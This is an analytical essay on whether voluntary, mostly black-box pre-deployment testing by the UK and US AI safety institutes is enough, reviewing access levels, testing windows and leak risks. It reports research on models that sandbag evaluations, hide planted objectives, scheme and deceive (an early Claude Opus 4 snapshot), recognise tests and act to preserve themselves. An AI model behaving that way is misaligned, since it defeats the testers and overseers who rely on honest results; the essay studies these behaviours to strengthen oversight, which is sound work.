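# Is voluntary, black-box testing by AI safety institutes too thin to change what AI companies do?

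## What are AI safety institutes, and what access do companies give them?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and researches advanced AI models. Its staff try to find out, often before a model goes on sale, whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological or chemical weapon, and how easily a user could get around its safeguards. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a brief for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists seven jurisdictions that had a similar body a year later: the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the EU.

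The institutes depend on companies for the models they test, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on servers they control. No law gives the British or American institute the power to demand a model. Critics at universities and think tanks argue that testing on these terms is too thin to change what companies do. How far they are right depends first on what the companies provide.

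The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). By December 2025 its staff had tested more than 30 frontier models (the most capable of their time), according to MLex (2025). One test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes UK AISI's caveat that the simulation has no active defenders. UK AISI also funds outside research, publishes free testing software and studies how chatbots sway political opinions.

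The American institute started with about a dozen staff and $10 million. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) read as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. It has since been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI, but most of the literature still uses CAISI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that the institute's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses foreign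 models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### From pledges to working agreements

The companies' promises came before the institutes. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. A month later, leading companies promised the Biden White House that outside experts would test their systems before release. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a group of companies backed a plan for governments to test new models before and after release. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), describes the American arrangement as a promise by companies to share details of their models with the new Commerce Department body and follow the administration's testing guidelines.

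None of these pledges was a contract. They did not specify how early "early access" would be, which version of a model it would cover, or what information would come with it. They also did not commit anyone to a particular response if the testers found a problem.

According to posts by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), pre-deployment testing (before a model reaches customers or the public) had begun by February 2024. That April, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share model access. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access before and after release. The two institutes then published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. UK AISI added a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft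 on high-risk capabilities and safeguards in May 2026.

These arrangements have lasted, but access varies by company and by model. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, while Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

### Four kinds of access

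"Access" can mean very different things, and the usual terms for describing it come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a paper about outside audits in general, adapted those terms to AI.

A tester with *black-box access* can only send inputs to a model and study its outputs. For example, the tester might word a request for help with a toxin in several hundred ways and record which versions the model answers.

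*Grey-box access* adds limited internal information or controls. The buyer can now plug in a diagnostic reader and see some of the engine's readings. With a language model, a tester might see the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. Two refusals with identical text may have very different probabilities, because the model came close to complying in one of them.

*White-box access* lets the tester examine and alter the model's inner workings. These include its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it behaves, and its activations, the values computed as it handles a particular input. A tester could look in the activations for signs that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, then alter those activations and check whether its answers change.

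*Outside-the-box access* gives a tester information about how a company built a model and plans to use it, such as the training data, documentation and the company's own test results. For a car, the equivalent would be the service history and the manufacturer's crash-test reports. A tester with the training data can check whether it included the test questions. If it did, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. A tester can have this information with or without access to the model's internals.

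Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which testers can run any analysis they like on the model through the company's systems but cannot copy its weights. This is meant to address the concern that deep access leads to leaks.

A company can give testers a more revealing model without changing the kind of access they have. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. For a test, they may switch off the filters or supply a *helpful-only model*, a version without the training that makes it refuse. The tester then learns far more about what the model can do, because refusals no longer hide it. But a tester who can still only send and read text has black-box access.

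Not everyone classifies access this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes access to helpful-only models as outside-the-box, along with the ability to fine-tune a model (train it further on examples the tester chooses). Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while other writers count limited fine-tuning as grey-box. One author may therefore call an institute's access "black-box" while another calls the same access "deep", so an itemised list of what the testers got is more informative than either label.

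### What the institutes receive

Brundage and colleagues come closest to providing such a list. They report that at the end of 2025, most outside testers got the same access as ordinary users, while a select few got early or privileged access, often through an interface that the company opened briefly before launch. Their examples of deeper access are the pre-deployment tests by UK AISI and CAISI, and pilots at METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models.

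To their knowledge, this deeper access has consisted of:

- testing through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model
- helpful-only versions of models
- the model's chain-of-thought, the written working it produces on the way to an answer
- a limited amount of non-public documentation
- one staff interview
- private assurances from companies about specific claims

The first two items are black-box access, chain-of-thought is grey-box, and the rest is outside-the-box. The institutes therefore get more than black-box access. But on this account, nobody had the weights or activations of a leading company's unreleased model, so the critics have good reason to say that white-box access is missing.

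The list covers the four organisations together, so it does not establish that either institute received every item. Where published sources ran out, the authors relied on their own experience. They also want a system of private auditors with deep access, and some of them work for organisations that could supply it. This gives them a reason to stress how little testers see at present, so their description of the two institutes as better served than most outside testers is somewhat more believable.

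UK AISI describes its own access more favourably. In a September 2025 post, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing "in-depth model access", including non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. Knowing how a safeguard works helps testers find its weaknesses. However, the post does not define "in-depth", and UK AISI needs the companies' goodwill for its next test. A July 2026 post gives more concrete evidence. In it, UK AISI describes attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, which ordinary customers cannot access.

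### The American terms in 2026

In the United States, the terms of access changed in 2026, and the new arrangements only partly involve CAISI. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access when they plan a release. The order also sets up classified benchmarks, which the National Security Agency (NSA) will administer (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Access and testing are both voluntary. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), and it does not make a good test result a condition of release.

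On August 3 a White House official announced that the administration had settled the details of a voluntary framework for measuring the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the news came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. Five weeks later the administration had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At that point outsiders could not tell whether the testers would get anything beyond black-box access.

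CAISI's part in this is also unclear. NIST gives it the unclassified evaluations, but the benchmarks under the June order are classified and belong to the NSA, so some of the most sensitive testing of hacking ability may bypass CAISI. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that in October Trump announced another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" that will coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and others. By November CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, ABC News reported.

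### No regulatory powers, by design

The institutes' reliance on voluntary cooperation is not specific to the US. Araujo and colleagues define the first institutes, those of the UK, the US and Japan, as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They class the EU's AI Office separately because it regulates the European market as well as doing similar technical work.

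This brief is mostly descriptive. Its summary mentions a worry that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality, but Araujo and colleagues attribute that worry to "some analysts" and also call the relationship "productively close". They do argue for having a dedicated body, because the most advanced models change so fast that governments need specialists to keep up, though agencies for particular sectors can deal with AI in their own fields. The brief is good evidence that the first institutes had no regulatory powers in 2024. Critics of the institutes can easily read more into it, but it is weak evidence that companies have influenced the institutes' findings, since it only reports a concern about what might happen.

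In 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reported. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps bring it more money.

### Three claims inside one complaint

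"Too thin" runs together three claims, each of which could be true while the other two are false.

One view is that institutes see too little, so their tests produce false negatives, missing some dangers that deeper access would have caught. Researchers can check this by giving testers different levels of access to the same flawed model and comparing what they find. Casper and colleagues make this argument about audits in general, so applying it to the institutes requires taking into account the grey-box and outside-the-box material they already get.

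Another concern is that institutes have too little time. A team with a model's full weights but only three days to study them might still miss a great deal. The relevant evidence is how long real tests lasted, and whether the testers had enough staff, computing power and background information to use that time.

The last claim is that institutes cannot act on what they find. Even with perfect tests, an institute without statutory power might be unable to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. But a company might fix a flaw even if no law required it to, because it would rather not release a model with that flaw. The relevant evidence is what companies changed after receiving an institute's findings and what happened when they refused access.

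## Does testing from the outside miss dangers that deeper access would find?

Casper and colleagues make the fullest case that outside testing misses dangers that deeper access would find. Their paper is about outside audits in general. It reviews earlier research and does not measure any institute's work. Three of the 21 authors work at Apollo Research, which would use the deeper access that the paper recommends. As far as the public knew when they wrote it in early 2024, outside testers of the leading models had received only black-box access and a few documents. The institutes have since had more than that, so the argument applies less strongly to them.

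The paper lists five limits of black-box testing:

- Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. They have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that ordinary test questions do not trigger.
- They cannot study the parts of a system separately. For example, they cannot examine a filter apart from the model behind it.
- Their results can mislead. A system may pass a statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without removing the flaw.
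- They cannot rely on explanations. When a language model gives reasons for an answer, those reasons often do not match the process that produced it.
- They learn little about repairs. The developer can train the model on the examples that failed, but this may leave the cause in place.

White-box access gives a tester more ways to find dangers. Software can use the model's internal values to work out which inputs are most likely to make it fail. This is faster than trial and error, and it finds failures caused by inputs that people would rarely think to try. The tester can also search the model's activations for signs of particular knowledge, or train the model a little more to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

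Outside-the-box information, such as a company's own test results and training data, helps a tester decide where to look. The test results show which dangers the company has not yet checked. The training data can reveal problems directly. For example, researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

The paper uses the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering, and finding none does not rule out pandering in conversations nobody tried. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier (a program that sorts examples into groups) to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If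 no classifier can do this, the model probably holds no information about the user's politics, which it would need in order to pander to them.

The method is informative only if the classifier fails, and even then a better classifier might have succeeded. Success proves little, because a model can represent the fact that a user is conservative and still give everyone the same answer. A capable model that has just processed the words "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere, so the auditor would often have to go back to reading conversations.

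### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Casper and colleagues also point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. A tester who makes an assumption can calculate how much a clean result is worth.

If a model fails on one query in every 1,000, the chance that 3,000 random queries all go well is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failure in 3,000 random queries can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that rate would still mean 10,000 failures a day. To be equally confident that the model fails less than about once a day, the tester would need about 30 million random queries without a failure.

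The calculation assumes that the test queries resemble a random sample of real use, but before release there is no real use to sample. Institutes also concentrate on dangerous subjects because this finds failures sooner, but a clean result from hand-picked questions does not show how often the model would fail in public use. Malicious users do not pick their questions at random either. Someone who finds the one wording in a billion that works can use it again and share it.

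White-box access does not remove this difficulty. A tester who understood a model's computations could in principle predict its behaviour on whole classes of inputs without trying each one, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model that thoroughly.

### An auditor's reply

Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits of algorithms, rejected all five points in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She thinks an auditor has to establish whether a system is harming people, and that the engineers who will fix it should find out why.

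She therefore concedes that black-box auditors cannot study components separately, get reliable explanations or say much about repairs, but she does not think they should be doing any of these things. She calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense", and she thinks an auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to look for fixable problems.

She disputes the other two points. Her audits use all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated actual people, so she does not have to guess which inputs matter. She also does not mind how a system reasons as long as it *consistently* passes a battery of discrimination tests.

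This is a strong reply for the systems she audits. If a lender's software wrongly turns down 5% of black applicants, the records of 3,000 such applicants will contain about 150 wrongful refusals, and the auditor can find the pattern without looking inside the software. But if a model gives usable help with a weapon once in a million queries, a tester who sends 3,000 random queries has a 0.3% chance of seeing it.

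An unreleased model also has no record of real use, so testers have to invent their inputs. Consistent passes in tests are reassuring only if the system behaves the same way in use. That is a fair assumption about a credit-scoring formula, but a less safe one about a language model that can tell a test from a real request. O'Neil's method also depends on access. She sometimes works with regulators or enforcement agencies that insist on getting a company's data, which the British and American institutes cannot do.

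Her division of labour suits the institutes better, since their main task is to establish whether a danger exists. But an institute that cannot order a company to fix a problem has to persuade it to, which is easier if the institute can explain what has gone wrong.

### Experiments with planted flaws

Several research groups have planted flaws in models and counted how many of the flaws testers could find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues had human teams investigate a model with a concealed objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams and one model are too few to tell how much any one kind of access contributed.

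UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a later experiment that comes closer to an institute's work. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that score below their real ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If a dangerous model did this during an institute's tests, the result would be a false negative. In the experiment, one team trained two of five models to underperform, and a second team had to work out which two.

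In the first round, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could look at activations but relied mainly on questioning the models and reading transcripts. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and named one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy.

In the second round, the testers had another 80 person-hours and were allowed to train the models. They caught the sandbagging model they had previously cleared and stopped suspecting one honest model. But they also lost confidence in their one correct verdict from the first round, so they finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

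That is a poor score, but later analysis gave a more favorable picture of deeper access. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, and with more time the testers would probably have caught the second one too. The same training also raised the scores of some honest models, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Activations gave useful evidence about one sandbagger but also produced false alarms, and the testers did not trust them.

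Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of testers and ten models, counting a practice round, are too few to support statistical guarantees. The opposing team was also trying to fool the testers, as a dishonest developer might, so flaws that arise by accident may be easier to find. Che, Casper and colleagues also found that testers who can alter a model can evaluate it more rigorously than those who can only study its inputs and outputs (*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, 2025).

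*AuditBench* is the main evidence on the other side. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests. They then trained the models further to make them less likely to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

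With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts and raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. No white-box tool did as well overall. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but on the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points compared with chat alone.

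White-box tools helped the agent find some hidden behaviours but not others. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found it in one of 16 runs by chat, in up to 14 with a white-box tool and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. Another model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but with a black-box tool it did so in almost every run.

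The white-box tools did poorly partly because the agent didn't use them well. In one case a tool revealed internal traces that clearly indicated the flaw, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A better investigator might get more from the same tools. All the main results also come from versions of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, with narrowly planted behaviours that may be easier to find than flaws that emerge in ordinary training. The finding that testers can manage without access to a model's internals is convenient for a company that keeps them private, but the researchers released their models and code, so others can check it.

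Even the best black-box tool failed in 42% of runs, and on the hardest group of models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points. Outside testing does miss things, but testers with access to activations cannot reliably find them using current tools. The evidence is better for letting testers train a model. *AuditBench* did not try this, but in the sandbagging experiment, training exposed the model that the testers had been ready to release.

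### A danger found from the outside

In December 2026 UK AISI published a result that shows how much a tester can learn from behaviour alone. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI wanted to see whether a model could find and exploit a route in on its own, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

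Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK institute's test network on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. The institute had spent five months building the network with a security firm, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

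The models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what the public could do with them. A misconfiguration also gave them more access at the start than the testers intended. Still, the hacking ability was severe and repeatable, and testers could see it without inspecting weights or activations.

A failure is much harder to interpret than a success, because a single success proves that a model can do something. GPT-5.6 Sol did not break in with the tools, instructions and budget that UK AISI gave it, but it might with better ones. A model that was sandbagging would have failed in the same way. So UK AISI's result shows that black-box testing can reveal a danger, but it is no evidence that such testing can rule one out.

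Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had already said that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level that includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. UK AISI's result supports that rating, but it did not reveal a danger that the company had missed. Independent confirmation is still useful, especially when the company has a commercial reason to play a danger down.

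### Would deeper access lead to leaks?

Companies object to deeper access mainly because it could let a model's weights leak. The weights are files, so anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards, and the company could not undo the leak.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out seven kinds of risk in giving outsiders access to AI models, including theft, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the test has ended. The paper, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, rates how serious each risk is for six types of access. It concludes that each step up in access allows a more rigorous test but carries more danger. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. It covers private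 evaluators and independent researchers but excludes government regulators, so it applies to the institutes only by analogy.

Ordinary access also carries risk. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a paper linked to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Bucknall and Trager (2023) note that a rival can cheaply improve its own model by training it on a better model's answers. Companies accept that risk whenever they sell access to a model.

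Several technical safeguards would keep the weights on the company's servers. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which testers work remotely. Both papers mention another option, in which testers develop their analysis on a mock model and the company runs it on the real one. Neither option is fully secure, because some combinations of internal values would let a tester reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for companies to contest particular requests. They also say that researchers still need to work out how to make a remote system both flexible and secure.

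A company could instead bring testers to its own premises and have them work on secured machines. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They suggest borrowing legal safeguards from financial auditing, such as confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest. They argue that with these measures auditors need be no more likely to leak secrets than employees, whom rival companies regularly try to hire. This is plausible, but they give no figures on leaks by either group.

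Bucknall and Trager focus more on who should get which kind of access. They would reserve the most sensitive access for the most trusted researchers, give each project only what it needs and have a board independent of the company's own research make these decisions. A trusted outside body could eventually act as an intermediary between companies and researchers. They recognise that somebody would have to define "trusted" fairly, and that such a body could breach competition law or concentrate power among the leading firms. They also found, from published research and 12 interviews, that simply querying a model was enough for many evaluations at the time, though perhaps not for evaluations of future models. Hurel and colleagues add familiar security rules, such as access that expires, and assign each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both.

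The objection that access could cause leaks is strongest against giving testers a copy of the weights, which few of these proposals require. It is weaker against letting testers train a model on the company's own servers, the kind of access with the best experimental support. OpenAI has sold ordinary customers a limited version of this access for some of its models. Companies may also have motives other than security for refusing. Casper and colleagues report that in 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

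Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside tester with white-box access to a leading company's unreleased model, so there is no public record of how well any of these safeguards would work on one.

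## Do institutes get enough time and information?

Permission to train a model has the best evidence behind it of any kind of deeper access, but it is slow to use because testers have to write training examples, run the training and interpret the results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats time as one of three parts of access, along with access to the model and information about it. The paper covers both private and governmental external evaluators. One of its five authors, Aidan Homewood, works at GovAI, and another, Stephen Casper, led the 2024 paper on black-box audits.

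They combine the three parts into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Meant for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, a helpful-only version, chain-of-thought, snapshots from different points in training, filters that testers can switch off | The standing instructions given to the model, sensitive topics in the training data, brief assurances about the company's own tests, a description of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models that pose low systemic risk |
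| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the testers' own data, probabilities of possible next words, the filters' responses | The company's test methods in detail, how the model connects to tools and data | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Activations and other internals, freer forms of fine-tuning, filters as separate components | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, and releases that depend on the test results |

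The scheme is inconsistent about time. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as leaving testers too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, yet they give it the same minimum time as AL2. They also worked from published accounts, so they may underestimate what companies give testers in private.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 access today. UK AISI and CAISI have already had parts of it, including several versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards and information about their known weaknesses. But Charnock and colleagues know of no company that has given any outsider access for more than 20 business days.

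### What information adds

Casper and colleagues argued that a company's documents show testers where to look. The documents also help testers interpret what they find. If a model gives no useful answer about a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or its standing instructions may forbid the subject. A tester who can read the instructions can tell which is more likely.

The company's own test results are useful in the same way, but an assurance about them is much less useful than a full report. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is reassuring, but METR cannot use it to check how OpenAI ran its tests or whether the safeguards were on.

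Companies also differ in what they give testers. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. They had the full chain-of-thought for Anthropic's three models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5, so they were less likely to notice if GPT-5 recognised that it was being tested.

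### A week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

There is little public evidence on how long institutes get to test a model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the length of the 2024 joint test only as "a limited period". Charnock and colleagues write in one place that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in another that outside testers had one week.

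According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report it published with the model, UK AISI received an early snapshot on 22 September 2025. Anthropic released the model on 29 September with the institute's findings already in the card, so UK AISI had under a week to test the model and write up the results. The card gives no start date for Apollo's testing.

Charnock and colleagues also report that testing lasted one week for Claude Sonnet 4, released that May. In its system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic mentions joint testing by the British and American institutes only for the larger Claude Opus 4, and does not say how long it lasted.

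No such figure is readily available for models released in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has sections on UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, cyber safeguards, alignment and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. That sounds like more than a few days' work, but several teams working in parallel could have done it quickly. Companies could resolve this by publishing the start and end dates of each test, which would reveal no secrets.

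The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, comes closest to setting an official standard. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues sometimes call this a requirement, which is too strong. The provision also concerns evaluations that companies run or commission to meet their EU duties, so it does not entitle UK AISI or CAISI to anything. UK AISI had about a quarter of those 20 days to test Sonnet 4.5.

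The week was still useful. UK AISI found that the snapshot's outputs mentioned being in a test 16.6% of the time, against 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. The snapshot also acted to preserve itself less often than either model. But the institute called its work a "preliminary exploration", relied on a testing tool and a scenario from Anthropic, and had taken only initial steps to check the self-preservation result.

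Apollo, an outside tester, found little deception but could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's own researchers could investigate further by suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Its behaviour then got worse in some scenarios, though no worse than that of Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

### What a short window rules out

Charnock and colleagues count three weeks or less as a short time for testing. They argue that testers can find obvious weaknesses in that time with tools they already have, but usually cannot do much more.

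When time is short, testers drop new tests first. Suppose a company has trained its model to operate a web browser. A hacking test built around typed commands won't cover browser use, so testers need to design new tasks, measure how well people do on them and check that the scoring works. If they have only a week, they will probably run the old test instead.

Some runs will then fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The simulated network drops a connection, the scoring program misreads a correct answer, or the model refuses one step of a task it could have finished. All of these look like inability in the results. Testers have to read the transcripts, find the cause, fix it and run the test again. If they find the fault on the last day, the low score may go into the report anyway.

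A test that runs without errors may still understate what the model can do, so testers try different instructions, give the model more time or better tools, and sometimes train it on similar tasks. Because they use each result to decide what to try next, doubling the staff does not fully make up for halving the time.

Testers also need to repeat tasks, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated network attack. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. Twenty successes in 100 attempts would narrow that to between about 13% and 29%. Testers can run attempts in parallel, but they then need more computing power and more people to read the transcripts.

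Better access can save some of this time. A tester who can see the probability of each possible answer to a multiple-choice question does not have to ask the question 100 times and count the answers. Charnock and colleagues suggest this access as a partial remedy for short testing windows. It helps less with a task like the network attack, where success depends on a long series of actions.

### How UK AISI tries to save time

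The institute explained its approach in the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from its first year. It was piloting three tiers of tests, with worrying or surprising results in one tier leading to the next:

- Light tests are automated. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- Standard tests add manual work, such as new ways of attacking the model, and take one to two weeks.
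- Elevated tests use teams of experts and sometimes trials with human participants. They can take several weeks.

On this timetable, a week is barely enough for the light tier, which the institute describes as having low accuracy. A model that triggered all three would need more than a month, so even the Code's 20 business days might be too few for the models that matter most. The tiers were an ideal the institute was still working towards, and it may have become faster since.

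An institute saves time mainly by having staff design the tests, agree the methods and draft the report before they receive the model. Most of the design work and some of the repairs are then done before the testing period starts. Preparation helps less with drawing out a model's full ability, because nobody knows in advance which instructions or tools will suit a new model.

The UK AI Security Institute also listed what it needs from companies: a helpful-only model, safeguards it can turn off, fine-tuning, regular talks with the company's own testers, and those testers' results. That falls somewhere between AL1 and AL2. It did not ask for activations or weights, so it asked for less than many of its critics want it to have.

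### Is the tested model the one on sale?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) argues that more time would not help if testers had the wrong test or the wrong model. The British research institute reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. These methods are good for finding out what practitioners worry about, but they cannot show how often each problem occurs.

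Developers might game the tests by training a model on the questions or by choosing tests it will pass. Government institutes have some protection against this, since they can write their own questions and keep them secret. UK AISI has said that evaluators may need guarantees that companies will not log their queries.

A model's safety also depends on the product and setting. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once it can send emails or run programs on someone's computer. Institutes can test a model with tools, but they cannot anticipate every product that other firms will build on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore concludes that testing must be combined with incident reporting, monitoring after release, and new legal powers for regulators.

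The third is that small changes to a model can have unpredictable effects, including the loss of safety features. The 2025 testing of Claude Opus 4 shows how much results can depend on the version. Apollo found that an early snapshot schemed and deceived so often that it advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions, and then trained the model to resist them. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but its own tests of similar scenarios led it to believe the problem was largely gone.

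That may well be right, but the public has only the company's word for it. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic compared the released model with the snapshots it had shared and found no significant differences on the behaviours studied. The gap between versions is sometimes large and sometimes negligible, and in both cases the company itself judged its size.

### The case against longer tests

Longer tests require more support from company staff and delay revenue from finished models. Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by September Mythos 5.1 was in the news. A wait of 20 business days before every such release would take up about a third of the time between versions.

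A company can avoid the delay and give testers more time by granting access while it is still training the model. But, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, the model may then change so much that the results no longer apply.

The best approach is probably to spend several weeks testing an early snapshot, then repeat the most informative tests on the final model, which should take days. Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, did something similar with Claude Opus 4 when it interviewed an intermediate snapshot and then checked its findings on the final version. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on similar "proxy" models that are available sooner, though it said nobody yet knew how to define "similar" precisely. Repeating tests on the final model would at least expose some of the differences between it and the proxy.

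Testing after release solves other parts of the problem, because testers have the released version, face no launch deadline, and can study the products people use. UK AISI already tests released models, and it has proposed new tests whenever a model gains important features or outsiders find a better way to draw out its abilities. The EU Code also expects companies to run lighter tests throughout a model's life and to monitor it once it is on the market.

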